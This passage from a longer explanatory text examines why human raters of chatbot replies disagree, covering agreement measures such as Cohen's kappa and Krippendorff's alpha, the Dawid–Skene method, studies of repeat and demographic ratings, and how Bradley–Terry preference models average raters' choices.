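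Members of a group also disagree with each other. Liam Kofi Bright has proposed treating a group's standpoint as the result of a hypothetical majority vote. Condorcet's jury theorem helps show when such a vote would be reliable. If each of 11 people has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 25% of the time. Voting therefore makes a group more reliable when its members tend to be right, but less reliable when they share a misconception. The hypothetical vote deserves more trust than a poll of the group as it is if we imagine that the voters have first compared their experiences and questioned what they were brought up to believe.

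### Choosing a panel of judges

Recruiting women may do little to help a company find raters who can tell which messages from a harasser are likely to lead to more, even though women are more likely than men to have had a persistent harasser. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men have had one. Suppose also that half of the people with that experience can judge such messages well, and so can a tenth of the people without it, perhaps because of their work or reading. Then 26 of the women and 18 of the men can judge the messages well.

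| People recruited | Share with the experience | Share who judge well |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 20% | 18% |
| Women | 40% | 26% |
| Anyone with the experience | 100% | 50% |
| Anyone without the experience | 0% | 10% |

If the company recruited at random, 22% of its raters would judge well. Recruiting only women would raise this to 26%, and recruiting only people who had been harassed would raise it to 50%. The company could do better by testing applicants on past cases in which it knows what the man did next. The test would also find the 14 good judges who have never been harassed, whom the company would miss if it asked only about experience.

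The company can learn more from a person's membership of a group when nearly all the members share the relevant experience. Almost everyone who uses a wheelchair has had trouble with steps, but women's experiences of harassment vary much more, and so do their views about it.

In this example, half of the people who have been harassed still judge badly. They may know what happened to them but not which parts were typical. The study by Munir and colleagues also suggests that experience alone may not change a rater's labels.

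The company can also teach the other raters by asking Ines and others to describe the signs that came before more messages, and then letting the raters practise on past cases. If this raised the share of good judges among people without the experience from 10% to 30%, there would be 42 of them instead of 14, which is more than the 30 among people who have been harassed. But the raters would learn the teachers' mistakes along with their insights, so the company should first check the signs against what the men did.

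Training of this kind helps less with judging how bad an outcome would be. Paul might learn to predict further messages as accurately as Ines and still underestimate how much they would harm the woman receiving them. Women who have received such messages can correct him, but each knows only how they affected her, and another woman might find the same messages easier or harder to bear.

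## How is agreement among raters measured, and can the measure tell error from lasting difference?

After a company collects labels from its raters, it usually checks how often the raters agree. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to the standard measures of agreement, that low agreement can mean the instructions were unclear, the raters had too little training, or the question was subjective.

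### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that two raters label the same way. With more than two raters, researchers average it over all pairs. Suppose Ines and Paul each label 100 replies. They both mark the same 40 harmful and the same 40 safe. Ines marks the other 20 harmful and Paul marks them safe, so their agreement is 80%.

They would sometimes agree even if neither had read the replies. Ines calls 60% of them harmful and Paul calls 40% harmful. If they kept those proportions but gave out the labels at random, both would say "harmful" on 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of replies and both would say "safe" on 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, so they would agree 48% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

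kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For Ines and Paul, kappa is (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or 0.62. It would be 1 if they always agreed, 0 if they agreed as often as random labels would, and negative if they agreed less often than that.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

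The two measures also define chance differently, as Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) explain in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own label proportions, while alpha pools everyone's labels. Half of Ines and Paul's pooled labels are "harmful", so the expected disagreement is 0.5. Their observed disagreement is 0.2, so alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.60. Alpha also works when some raters skipped some items, and on a five-point scale it can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

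Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, it depends on how common each label is. If two raters are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right on 81% of replies and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If half of the replies are harmful, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are harmful, each rater says "harmful" about 14% of the time, chance agreement rises to 76%, and kappa falls to 0.25, though the raters are as accurate as before. A high kappa doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two raters who gave the wrong label every time would agree perfectly.

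### Two panels with the same kappa

Kappa also doesn't show why raters disagree. Two large panels can have the same kappa even though their members disagree for different reasons. Suppose each member of both panels calls half of the replies harmful. On the first panel, every reply has a right label, and each rater gives it 90% of the time and errs at random otherwise. On the second, nobody makes mistakes. Everyone agrees about 64% of the replies, but the other 36% divide the panel into two equal camps. On each of these replies, one camp always says "harmful" and the other always says "safe".

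Two raters from the first panel agree 82% of the time, as before. Two raters picked at random from the second panel agree on the undisputed 64% of replies. They agree on the disputed 36% only if they belong to the same camp, which happens half the time, so they agree on 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 82% of replies. Chance agreement is 50% on both panels, so kappa is 0.64 on both, even though the disagreement is all rater error on the first panel and all lasting difference on the second.

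The company could tell the panels apart by asking the raters to label the same replies again after they had forgotten their first answers. A rater on the first panel gives the same label twice if they are right both times or wrong both times, which happens 82% of the time. A rater on the second panel repeats every label. For labels with two options, there is a general rule:

disagreement between raters − disagreement of raters with themselves = 2 × V,

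where V is the variance among raters in their probability of calling a given reply harmful, averaged over replies. The left side is 0.18 − 0.18 = 0 for the first panel and 0.18 − 0 = 0.18 for the second. If raters agreed with each other 82% of the time and with themselves 91% of the time, about half of their disagreement would come from differences that last.

The vote count for each label also helps if enough people label each reply. If ten randomly chosen raters label every reply, the votes divide as follows.

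| Votes on a reply | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 35% | 64% |
| 9–1 | 39% | 1% |
| 8–2 | 19% | 3% |
| 7–3 or closer | 7% | 32% |

Random slips mostly produce one or two dissenters, while the camps produce closer votes. But with three raters per reply, both panels are unanimous on 73% of replies and split two to one on the other 27%, so the company needs at least four labels per reply to see any difference in the votes.

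Even then, a close vote may come from guessing. Suppose the raters on a third panel find 64% of the replies easy and guess on the rest. Their kappa and their votes match those of the second panel, but they repeat their own labels only 82% of the time. Comparing pairs of raters would also reveal the guessing. On the second panel, two members of the same camp have a kappa of 1, and two members of opposite camps have a kappa of 0.28. On the third panel, every pair has a kappa of about 0.64. This comparison requires pairs who have labelled many of the same replies. With 100 shared replies, a kappa of 0.64 has a margin of error of about 0.15.

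### Estimating each rater's error rate

A company with only one label from each rater might still try to work out which raters to trust. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) proposed a way to do this for patient records when several doctors have recorded different answers and nobody knows the true one. Applied to safety labels, the method assumes that every item has one true label, "harmful" or "safe", and that each rater has a fixed probability of giving each label in either case.

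The calculation can start by treating the majority label as the truth. It estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their labels with that first guess, then uses the error rates to improve the guess. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

Improving the guess uses Bayes' rule. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, retold here with harmful and safe replies, 20% of replies are harmful, so the prior odds are 1/4. Two raters say "harmful" and a third says "safe". The first rater says "harmful" for 75% of harmful replies and 40% of safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. The second does so for 65% and 30%, a ratio of 2.2. The third says "safe" for 10% of harmful replies and 80% of safe ones, a ratio of 1/8. The posterior odds are 1/4 × 1.9 × 2.2 × 1/8 = 0.13, so the probability that the reply is harmful is 0.11. The result goes against the majority because the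 third rater is much more reliable than the other two and harmful replies are uncommon.

This is useful when many raters answer at random. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) explains that majority voting performs poorly then, because the careless raters outvote the experts, while the Dawid–Skene method can identify the experts. But the method can do worse than majority voting when some raters are expert in only one type of item. It assumes a rater's error rates are the same for every item, so Ines's label would count as much on a reply about medication as on a reply about harassment.

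The method also treats a consistent minority as unreliable. Suppose Ines and four other raters label 100 replies. The other four always agree, and they mark 30 harmful and 70 safe. Ines marks the same 30 harmful, along with 20 others that advise someone to answer a harasser, and she would mark those 20 the same way tomorrow. The method takes the four raters' labels as the truth and counts Ines as wrong on 20 of the 70 replies they marked safe. A careless rater who agreed with the four except for clicking "harmful" by accident on 20 of those 70 would get the same error rates. Because the method compares raters only with each other, the result would be the same even if following the advice in all 20 replies had led to more messages from the harasser.

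In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated this problem on a larger scale with 150 artificial raters, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority whose true opinion differed from the majority's on some items. As those items became more common, majority voting, the Dawid–Skene method and three related methods still recovered the majority's labels but got more of the minority's wrong. The researchers warn that such methods can lead a company to mistake good raters for poor ones.

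The proposed method estimates a separate true label for each group, and in the simulation it recovered most of the labels for both groups. But the simulated raters fitted its assumptions, since everyone in a group shared the same opinion and the method was given each rater's group. If a company grouped its raters by gender when the real division was between people who had been harassed and people who had not, the method would miss much of the difference.

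### Do raters repeat their own judgments?

All of these methods have to infer from one round of labels what raters would do in a second, but some researchers have asked people the same questions again. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6–20% of the time. They did so more often when several considerations favoured each patient. In an earlier study with ten sessions, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) found that people changed their answers to controversial comparisons around 10–18% of the time.

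Choices between chatbot responses may be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One response drew on personal details about them and the other did not. Ten of them came back three days later and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They did so 74% of the time if they had first called it much better and 59% if they had called it slightly better.

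With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could easily be between 57% and 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Still, these people were judging answers to their own questions, so they were in the best position to know what the person asking wanted. If we set ties aside, people who each have a favourite and choose it 80% of the time would produce a rate of 68%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two such people with the same favourite would also agree with each other only 68% of the time, even with no lasting difference between them.

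A changed answer is not always an error. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and it is impossible to tell which from their choices alone. Zhang and colleagues point out in their taxonomy of disagreements that, over longer periods, a rater may relabel a comment because their beliefs have changed.

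Someone can also be consistent about one part of a judgment but not another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story, then repeat the task months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. The changes followed a pattern, since the labels came in much the same order both times but started one step apart. The study covers only one reader, but a rater of chatbot replies might likewise notice the same risky sentence every time and be unsure whether to call it harmful.

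A more direct approach is to ask raters whether they stand by their labels. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024) had people judge whether one sentence follows from another and explain their labels. The same people reviewed the labels and explanations in a second round, and the researchers counted a label as an error only if the person who gave it then rejected it. By this test, Ines's 20 extra labels would be errors only if she withdrew them.

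### Raters without a settled view

Some raters may have no opinion on what they are asked. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine raters' answers. They draw on a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people's answers to the same political question at different times were almost unrelated.

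Ghafouri and colleagues place answers on a spectrum from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. People give non-attitudes only because the form requires an answer, while genuine preferences tend to be stable. Preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever they notice fall in between. Raters can also give wrong answers because they misunderstood the task or the scale. To locate an answer on the spectrum, the researchers propose checking whether a rater answers similarly when the same item is repeated later, when it is reworded without changing its meaning, when the options are reordered, and when other items raise the same issue.

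They applied some of these checks to two existing collections of ratings. In one, a rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes. In the other collection, raters scored how harmful it would be to answer various requests. For pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. These classifications depend on the researchers' judgment of which requests mean the same thing and which exchanges nobody could have a real opinion about.

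In one study, removing the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency was not just random noise that would cancel out.

However, the researchers measured consistency by how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random selections of that person's scores, because the raters had not scored the same request twice. Someone who gave 5 to a mild request about privacy and 95 to a dangerous one could therefore count as inconsistent, even if they would give both scores again. Keeping only some of the raters can also change close verdicts, whichever ones a company keeps. In simulations with five raters per request, using only the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and using only the less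 consistent half changed 11. The verdicts depend on whose ratings the company uses, but the analysis does not show that the excluded raters had no real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether excluding inconsistent raters would improve a preference model.

### What a project needs to collect

Before a company treats disagreement among its raters as meaningful, it needs to keep every rater's labels, with a code for each person, instead of storing only the majority label. It also needs labels from well over three people for at least a sample of items, and repeat ratings, in which a rater labels the same item again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Twenty repeats would usually be enough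 to tell the first two panels apart, since a rater who gives the same label again 82% of the time has a 2% chance of matching all 20 earlier labels.

Some of the repeats should swap the order of the two responses, because a rater who always picks the one on the left would otherwise look perfectly consistent. An "unsure" option would let people without an opinion avoid guessing. The company should also ask raters for their reasons on a sample of disputed items, explain the instructions again and let them change their labels. Otherwise a rater who misunderstood the task, as some did in the study by Oesterling and colleagues, could also look perfectly consistent.

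A rater who passes all these checks may still be judging badly. For example, someone who always chooses the longer response will do so again next week, even if it is inaccurate. James notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments, which can raise agreement for the wrong reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone can apply an odd interpretation of "harmful" with perfect consistency.

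So even if Ines and Paul each repeat their labels every time, the company still has to compare their predictions with what happened to women who wrote back. If they differ over values, the company can only check that each of them understood the question, knew the relevant facts and still gave the same answer as before.

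## Do human raters disagree in the way these accounts predict?

If Ines and Paul each give the same labels again and still disagree, the reason may be that she has been harassed and he has not, but it may also be that she is a stricter judge or dislikes long replies. The theories of disagreement suggest four patterns we should find in raters' labels if different experience causes their lasting differences.

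| Expected pattern | Why the theories suggest it |
|---|---|
| Disagreement follows relevant experience more closely than broad demographic groups | In standpoint theory, belonging to a group does not guarantee the understanding that its members can reach |
| Disagreement concentrates on ambiguous items | People's assumptions about the light affected the colour of the dress because the photograph left the light unclear |
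| More raters do not shrink it | In the Bayesian models, people who give the same evidence different likelihood ratios can stay apart however much of it they see |
| Clearer instructions and discussion remove only part of it | People cannot fully pass on their private evidence |

Carelessness and confusion could produce some of the same patterns. Raters guess more often on hard items, for example, so disagreement on ambiguous items is by itself only weak evidence that experience matters.

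### Raters who know the subject at first hand

*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared two local experts from Chicago with two social work students. All four marked whether each of 1,851 tweets with images expressed aggression, loss or substance use. The researchers had collected the tweets in 2017 from 173 people linked online to a teenage gang member. A violence prevention organisation chose the experts for their knowledge of the area's language and gangs. The students lacked that background, so they received training that included a week of reading other people's tweets and 100 practice labels. The table gives the correlations between the raters' labels, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

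| Raters compared | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two students | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| The two local experts | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Students and experts | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The students agreed with the experts on loss and substance use about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but they agreed less well on aggression. The experts marked 13% and 20% of the tweets as aggressive, and the students marked 3% and 5%. In about 95% of the disagreements about aggression, the experts saw it and the students did not.

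Hand gestures caused much of this disagreement. The groups disagreed about aggression on 19% of all tweets but 42% of those showing a hand gesture. The experts could tell "throwing up" a gang's sign, which claims membership, from "throwing down" the sign, which insults the gang. A hand gesture did not make either student significantly more likely to mark a tweet as aggressive. Patton and colleagues point out that hiring more students would probably not have revealed what the gestures meant.

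One of the students was African American, as were both experts, so these results fit the idea that relevant experience matters more than demographic group. But four raters are too few to establish this, and the two pairs differed in other ways. The students had learned to consider alternative meanings, while the experts received no definitions. The researchers also suggest that the experts may have preferred to err on the side of caution, because missing a threat could lead to the death of someone they knew, and that the students may have been wary of stereotyping young Black people.

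If so, the two groups could have agreed about how likely a threat was and still given different labels. A rater who thinks missing a real threat is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm should mark a tweet as aggressive whenever the chance of a threat is above 10%. Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should do so only when the chance is above 50%.

Experience can also make raters less accurate. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes lived experience as a form of expertise, but it also cites a study in which people marked whether a text stated a certain medical relationship. Medical experts were more likely than others to mark the relationship as stated when it was not, because they already knew it was real.

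Other researchers have used race as a rough guide to experience. Larimore, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) collected ratings of 5,188 tweets from 291 people and found that White and non-White raters differed significantly on tweets about some racially charged topics. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, cite this study as evidence that White raters are far less competent than Black raters at recognising anti-Black racism. They argue that no guidelines can substitute for a lifetime of experience. But the study compared White raters with all non-White raters together, and a difference in ratings does not show which group was right. The Chicago results also suggest that training can sometimes be enough, at least for recognising loss and substance use.

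### What demographic groups predict

Race and gender can be poor guides to individual ratings even if experience has a large effect. Suppose again that 40% of women and 20% of men have had a persistent harasser. Suppose also that people with that experience mark a certain reply as harmful 70% of the time, and other people do so 40% of the time. Women will then mark it as harmful 52% of the time and men 46%, a gap of only 6 percentage points, compared with 30 between people with and without the experience.

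Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographic traits help predict individual ratings. They took 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 raters from the data Kumar and colleagues had collected, and trained a model that learned each rater's habits from that rater's own ratings. They then added raters' gender, age, education or sexual orientation to the model. None of these traits significantly improved its predictions, and grouping raters at random worked about as well. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that an individual will behave like the average member of their group.

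This model had already learned how each person rated, so demographic traits may have had little to add. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) therefore also tried to predict the ratings of people whose labels the model had never seen. They combined five collections, in which 2,614 people in the United States gave 147,297 ratings of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive texts were. For new raters, adding age, gender, race and education to the text barely improved the predictions.

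When the model had been given other ratings by the same person, an arbitrary ID number for that person improved its predictions much more than demographic traits did. The traits helped mainly when nobody else had the same combination of them, so that the combination identified the person.

So individual raters have consistent habits that broad demographic groups don't capture. Different experiences could explain those habits, but neither study recorded raters' relevant experience. Some raters may just be stricter than others, or avoid the ends of the scale.

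A study in *Analytic Racecraft* (Martinez, 2024) suggests that differences in strictness cannot fully explain why raters disagree. *Is psychology getting race wrong?* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 368 Black, Latino and White participants in the study rated how racist anti-immigrant tweets were, repeatedly over three rounds. White participants gave lower ratings on average, but people in the same racial category disagreed with each other as much as people in the whole sample did. They also ranked the tweets in different orders, which they would not have done if some were simply stricter than others. A second study with 301 participants produced the same results.

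Some of the disagreement was correlated with political ideology and with beliefs about whether racial inequality comes from a lack of effort. Such beliefs may come from people's own experience, but also from their parents or from what they read. Martinez also excluded 62 of the 368 participants because their ratings were too inconsistent from one round to the next, so an ordinary group of raters would probably include more people who change their minds or guess.

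Groups may also disagree because one knows something the other could learn. In *The Marley Hypothesis*, a study of American students, White participants perceived less racism than Black participants and were worse at telling historical facts about racism from fiction. The difference in knowledge partly explained the difference in perception. If knowledge is the cause, a history course might narrow the gap. But the study used surveys, which don't establish the direction of cause, and students who already perceived more racism may have read more about its history.

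### Having an experience and drawing on it

Munir and colleagues came closer to testing relevant experience, because they recruited raters for it. They compared immigrants with people born in the country where they lived for posts about immigration; members of minority religions with Christians and non-religious people for posts about religion; and heterosexual men with everyone else for posts about gender. All 52 raters recruited for relevant experience confirmed that they had it, and so did 7 of the other 52.

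Among raters who labelled the posts without the guided conversation, those recruited for experience gave an average harm rating of 2.88 out of 5, and the others gave 2.68. This gap accounts for less than 1% of the variation in these raters' scores. Experience could still matter more if it led people to rate some posts higher and others lower, because the differences would then cancel out in the average. The guided conversation seems to have had a similar effect on the posts about gender. Their average rating hardly changed, but the individual ratings became more spread out.

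The raters' written explanations suggest that the conversation led them to draw more on their own position, such as an episode from their life or a kind of rhetoric they recognised. The share of explanations that did so was 21% without the conversation and 51% with it. The raters not recruited for experience changed most. The share of their explanations that mentioned some aspect of their own background rose from 10% to 48%. They often mentioned experience that the study had not recruited for. Some of the heterosexual men, for example, explained their judgments about gender by their social class or the region where they grew up.

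These percentages come from the explanations of only 24 raters. A chatbot held the conversations and wrote each rater a summary to consult while labelling. The researchers checked 12 summaries and found that 5 included something the conversation did not support. The researchers also wrote the posts to divide people with different backgrounds, and they expect the conversation to have a smaller effect on ordinary material.

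In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 raters which parts of their background had affected each of their judgments about whether a text was fair. The parts they named changed from text to text, and reflecting on them led some raters to reconsider their views. People can be wrong about what influenced them, so their answers don't show how much their backgrounds affected the labels. But if the experience that matters changes from item to item, a form that raters fill in once, when hired, will miss much of it.

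### Ambiguous items

Raters tend to agree about blatant cases. Martinez included tweets that ranged from calls for violence to coded political language, and people of all backgrounds tended to find the more aggressive ones more racist. A picture of someone holding a gun can be a threat or a pose, and in the Chicago study the two students disagreed about aggression on 37% of the tweets with an image of a handgun, compared with 6% of all tweets.

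Raters may also disagree about ambiguous items because they are guessing, but a 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues gives some evidence that this is not the only reason. They separated the texts by whether raters mostly agreed, and checked how well their model reproduced the spread of ratings for each text. Giving the model the raters' identities made little difference for the texts that raters mostly agreed about, but improved its performance on the disputed ones. The identities would have helped little there if raters had only been guessing.

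This resembles the experiments with pink Crocs, in which people's assumptions about the socks mattered only under coloured light. But the model may have learned little more than which raters tend to give high scores, without learning how their experience affected their reading of a particular text.

### Larger panels

Hiring more raters lets a company measure more precisely how opinion is divided, but does not make opinion less divided. This is true even if all the disagreement comes from mistakes. If each rater clicks the wrong button 10% of the time, about 10% of the labels will be wrong whether there are 10 raters or 1,000. So disagreement that persists in a large panel is weak evidence of lasting differences between raters, and the distribution of their ratings can be more informative.

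A 2019 study by Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski collected 50 ratings for each of about 500 pairs of sentences. Raters used a sliding scale to say how likely one sentence was to be true if the other was. If they had roughly the same answer in mind, their ratings would have clustered around one point, but on about a fifth of the pairs, the ratings were better described by more than one cluster. Raters also continued to disagree when they saw more of the surrounding text, so missing context does not fully explain the disagreement. The study did not trace the clusters to raters' experience, and people can also disagree about what a sentence implies because they use a word differently.

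The 350 chatbot conversations that Oesterling and colleagues analysed come from DICES, a collection of safety ratings compiled by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues. Orlikowski and colleagues report that, after low-quality raters were removed, these conversations have 36,050 ratings from 104 people, or about 103 per conversation. With that many ratings, the vote share for a conversation has a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points. If opinion on a conversation is really divided 60–40, a panel of this size will show a clear division, whereas a panel of five would be unanimous about 9% of the time.

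But one rating per person cannot show whether people would give the same rating again. The 2025 study offers indirect evidence that some would, because using the rater's identity improved predictions for DICES and the other four collections.

PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues published in 2024, is larger and more international, with 1,500 people from 75 countries. But each person rated responses from their own conversations with chatbots, so people mostly rated different responses. PRISM can therefore show what different people ask about and like, but it is less useful for measuring how much they disagree about the same response.

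### Instructions, training and discussion

Clearer instructions can produce agreement without changing anyone's opinion. If the company tells its raters to mark as harmful any advice to answer a harasser, Paul can follow the rule and still think the advice is sensible. So a drop in split votes after the instructions change doesn't show that the raters had been confused.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) argues that better training and guidelines can reduce errors, but cannot and should not remove differences that reflect people's perspectives. The Chicago study contains examples of both. The students sometimes misunderstood "asl", which in these tweets meant "as hell", and they disagreed about substance use on four of the seven tweets that contained the term. One sentence of explanation could have cleared this up. But after about two weeks of training, the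 students were still far from the experts on aggression. Without a group of untrained students for comparison, we can't tell how much the training narrowed the gap.

Few studies let raters discuss their disagreements. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Mike Schaekermann and colleagues had online workers do so for two tasks, one with objective answers and a more subjective one, recognising sarcasm. Discussion settled some cases but not others. The outcome depended on how divided the workers were at first, why they disagreed, and how much and how well they discussed the case. We would expect this if some disagreements come from slips and others have deeper causes. But people may also give in because they are tired or outnumbered, so they may still disagree even when a case seems settled.

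Munir and colleagues approximated a discussion after their raters had finished labelling. They showed each rater up to three posts that other people had labelled differently, along with those people's reasons, and asked for a written reflection. Of the 24 raters whose reflections they analysed, 13 attributed the disagreement to something in their own background, and another 6 described a general method of reading posts. The researchers did not ask for new labels, so the study cannot show how many raters would have changed their minds after reading the other side's reasons.

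### Style and unclear requests as a rival explanation

Most of these studies concern toxicity, racism or harm, where it is easy to see how a person's history could matter. Companies also ask raters to compare responses to everyday requests, and many disagreements about these can be explained without reference to the raters' histories. For example, someone can prefer a short answer without having any experience relevant to the question.

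Zhang and colleagues found in *Diverging Preferences* that raters disagreed on about 31% of the pairs in their two collections combined. This figure excludes pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Because a pair could have several causes, we can only work out the smallest and largest share of disagreements that a group of causes could account for. For example, if length affected 38% of the disputed pairs, layout 20% and literary taste 14%, then together they affected at least 38%, if the pairs overlapped completely, and at most 72%, if no pair had more than one of these causes.

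| Possible cause of the disagreement | First collection (MultiPref) | Second collection (HelpSteer2) |
|---|---|---|
| Length, layout or literary taste | 38–72% | 44–98% |
| A request open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety, refusals or technical difficulty | 20–51% | 10–14% |

The last row contains the disagreements that relevant experience seems most likely to explain. A rater's history might affect whether they think a chatbot should refuse a request, or how technical an explanation they want. Experience could therefore account for up to about half of the disagreements in the first collection and about a seventh in the second. The true shares could be far lower, since someone might object to a refusal only because it sounds preachy. Nobody asked these raters about their experience, so we can't tell.

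Style is better supported as an explanation, since it affected at least 38% of the disagreements in one collection and 44% in the other. These figures are also rough, because the researchers read at most 150 disputed pairs from each collection and agreed only moderately with each other about the causes. Experience may also shape which style a rater prefers. For example, a nurse who reads instructions during a busy shift might come to prefer short lists. But preferring short lists is different from knowing something about the subject that other raters do not.

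The same figures show roughly how much clearer requests and fewer errors could reduce disagreement. Even if fixing these problems made raters unanimous on every affected pair, it would settle at most 34% of the disagreements in the first collection and 46% in the second. Most disagreements would remain, as the theories predict, but many of them would be about style.

No comparable breakdown exists for judgments of harm. Judging by the made-up figures about harassment, experience could have a large effect on individual raters and still explain little of their overall disagreement. With equal numbers of men and women, two raters chosen at random would disagree about the reply 50% of the time. If the company only paired raters who matched on whether they had had a persistent harasser, they would still disagree 46% of the time.

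None of these studies isolates experience as the cause of disagreement. The experts and students in Chicago differed in training and in what they stood to lose, as well as in experience. The surveys also compared people who differed in many other ways. Munir and colleagues changed whether raters thought about their experience before labelling, but not what experience they had. Researchers cannot choose people at random to be harassed to see how their labels change. Andreoni and Mylovanov did give people different private evidence at random, and it produced the disagreement they expected, but that evidence was the colour of a ball rather than personal experience.

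## What is lost when a preference model averages its raters?

A company has to turn its raters' choices into scores whether or not it knows why they disagree. It usually does so with the Bradley–Terry model, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the basis of the most common way to train a preference model. If the preference model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

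P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Solving for the lead gives

r(A) − r(B) = log(P / (1 − P)),

which is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. With a single pair of responses, the best fit makes P equal to the vote share. If 60% of raters choose A, the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405.

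Very different panels can produce a 60–40 vote for A. Every rater might be nearly indifferent and pick A 60% of the time, or 60% of the raters might always pick A and the other 40% always pick B. The gap between the two scores is 0.405 in both cases, so the company cannot tell from the scores which kind of panel it has.

Keeping only majority labels loses more. Suppose the company has many pairs like this one, gets three votes on each and trains on the majority choice. A-type responses then win 65% of the pairs, and the gap rises to 0.61. As the panels grow, the A-type share approaches 100% and the gap increases without limit, even though 40% of raters still prefer the other response.

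Training the chatbot can widen a modest gap further. Developers usually reward high scores but penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard formula, which Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, set out, the best chatbot gives each response with a probability proportional to

earlier probability × e^(score / β),

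where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If the chatbot was equally likely to give A and B before training, a gap of 0.405 leads it to give A 60% of the time when β is 1. When β is 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time.

### When the majority barely minds

Suppose response A advises the woman to write back calmly and B advises her not to answer. Most raters slightly prefer A, but a minority who have been through something similar think A is worthless.

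| Raters | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.9 | A |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | B |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.94 | |

If everyone picks the response they value more, A wins by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score, even though raters value B far more on average. Pooled training counts choices instead of averaging how much raters value each response, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

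The result depends on raters always picking the response they prefer. If they chose with the randomness that the Bradley–Terry formula describes, the 60% who prefer A would pick it only 52% of the time, because they value the two responses almost equally. The other 40% would pick B 73% of the time. A would get 42% of the votes, and the model would correctly rank B first. How consistently raters pick a response gives some information about how strongly they prefer it.

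Even when raters choose with some randomness, their votes don't always carry enough information about how strongly they feel. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of raters value A at 1 more than B, while 30% value it at 10 less. On average A is worth 2.3 less than B, yet it gets 51% of the votes. The 30% already pick B practically every time, so a stronger preference would not win B more votes.

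All these averages assume that a unit of value means the same thing for every rater. If the only evidence of how strongly raters prefer something is how consistently they choose it, someone who always picks the reply with bullet points will seem to care as much about layout as Ines does about safety.

### Pooled choices follow the Borda count

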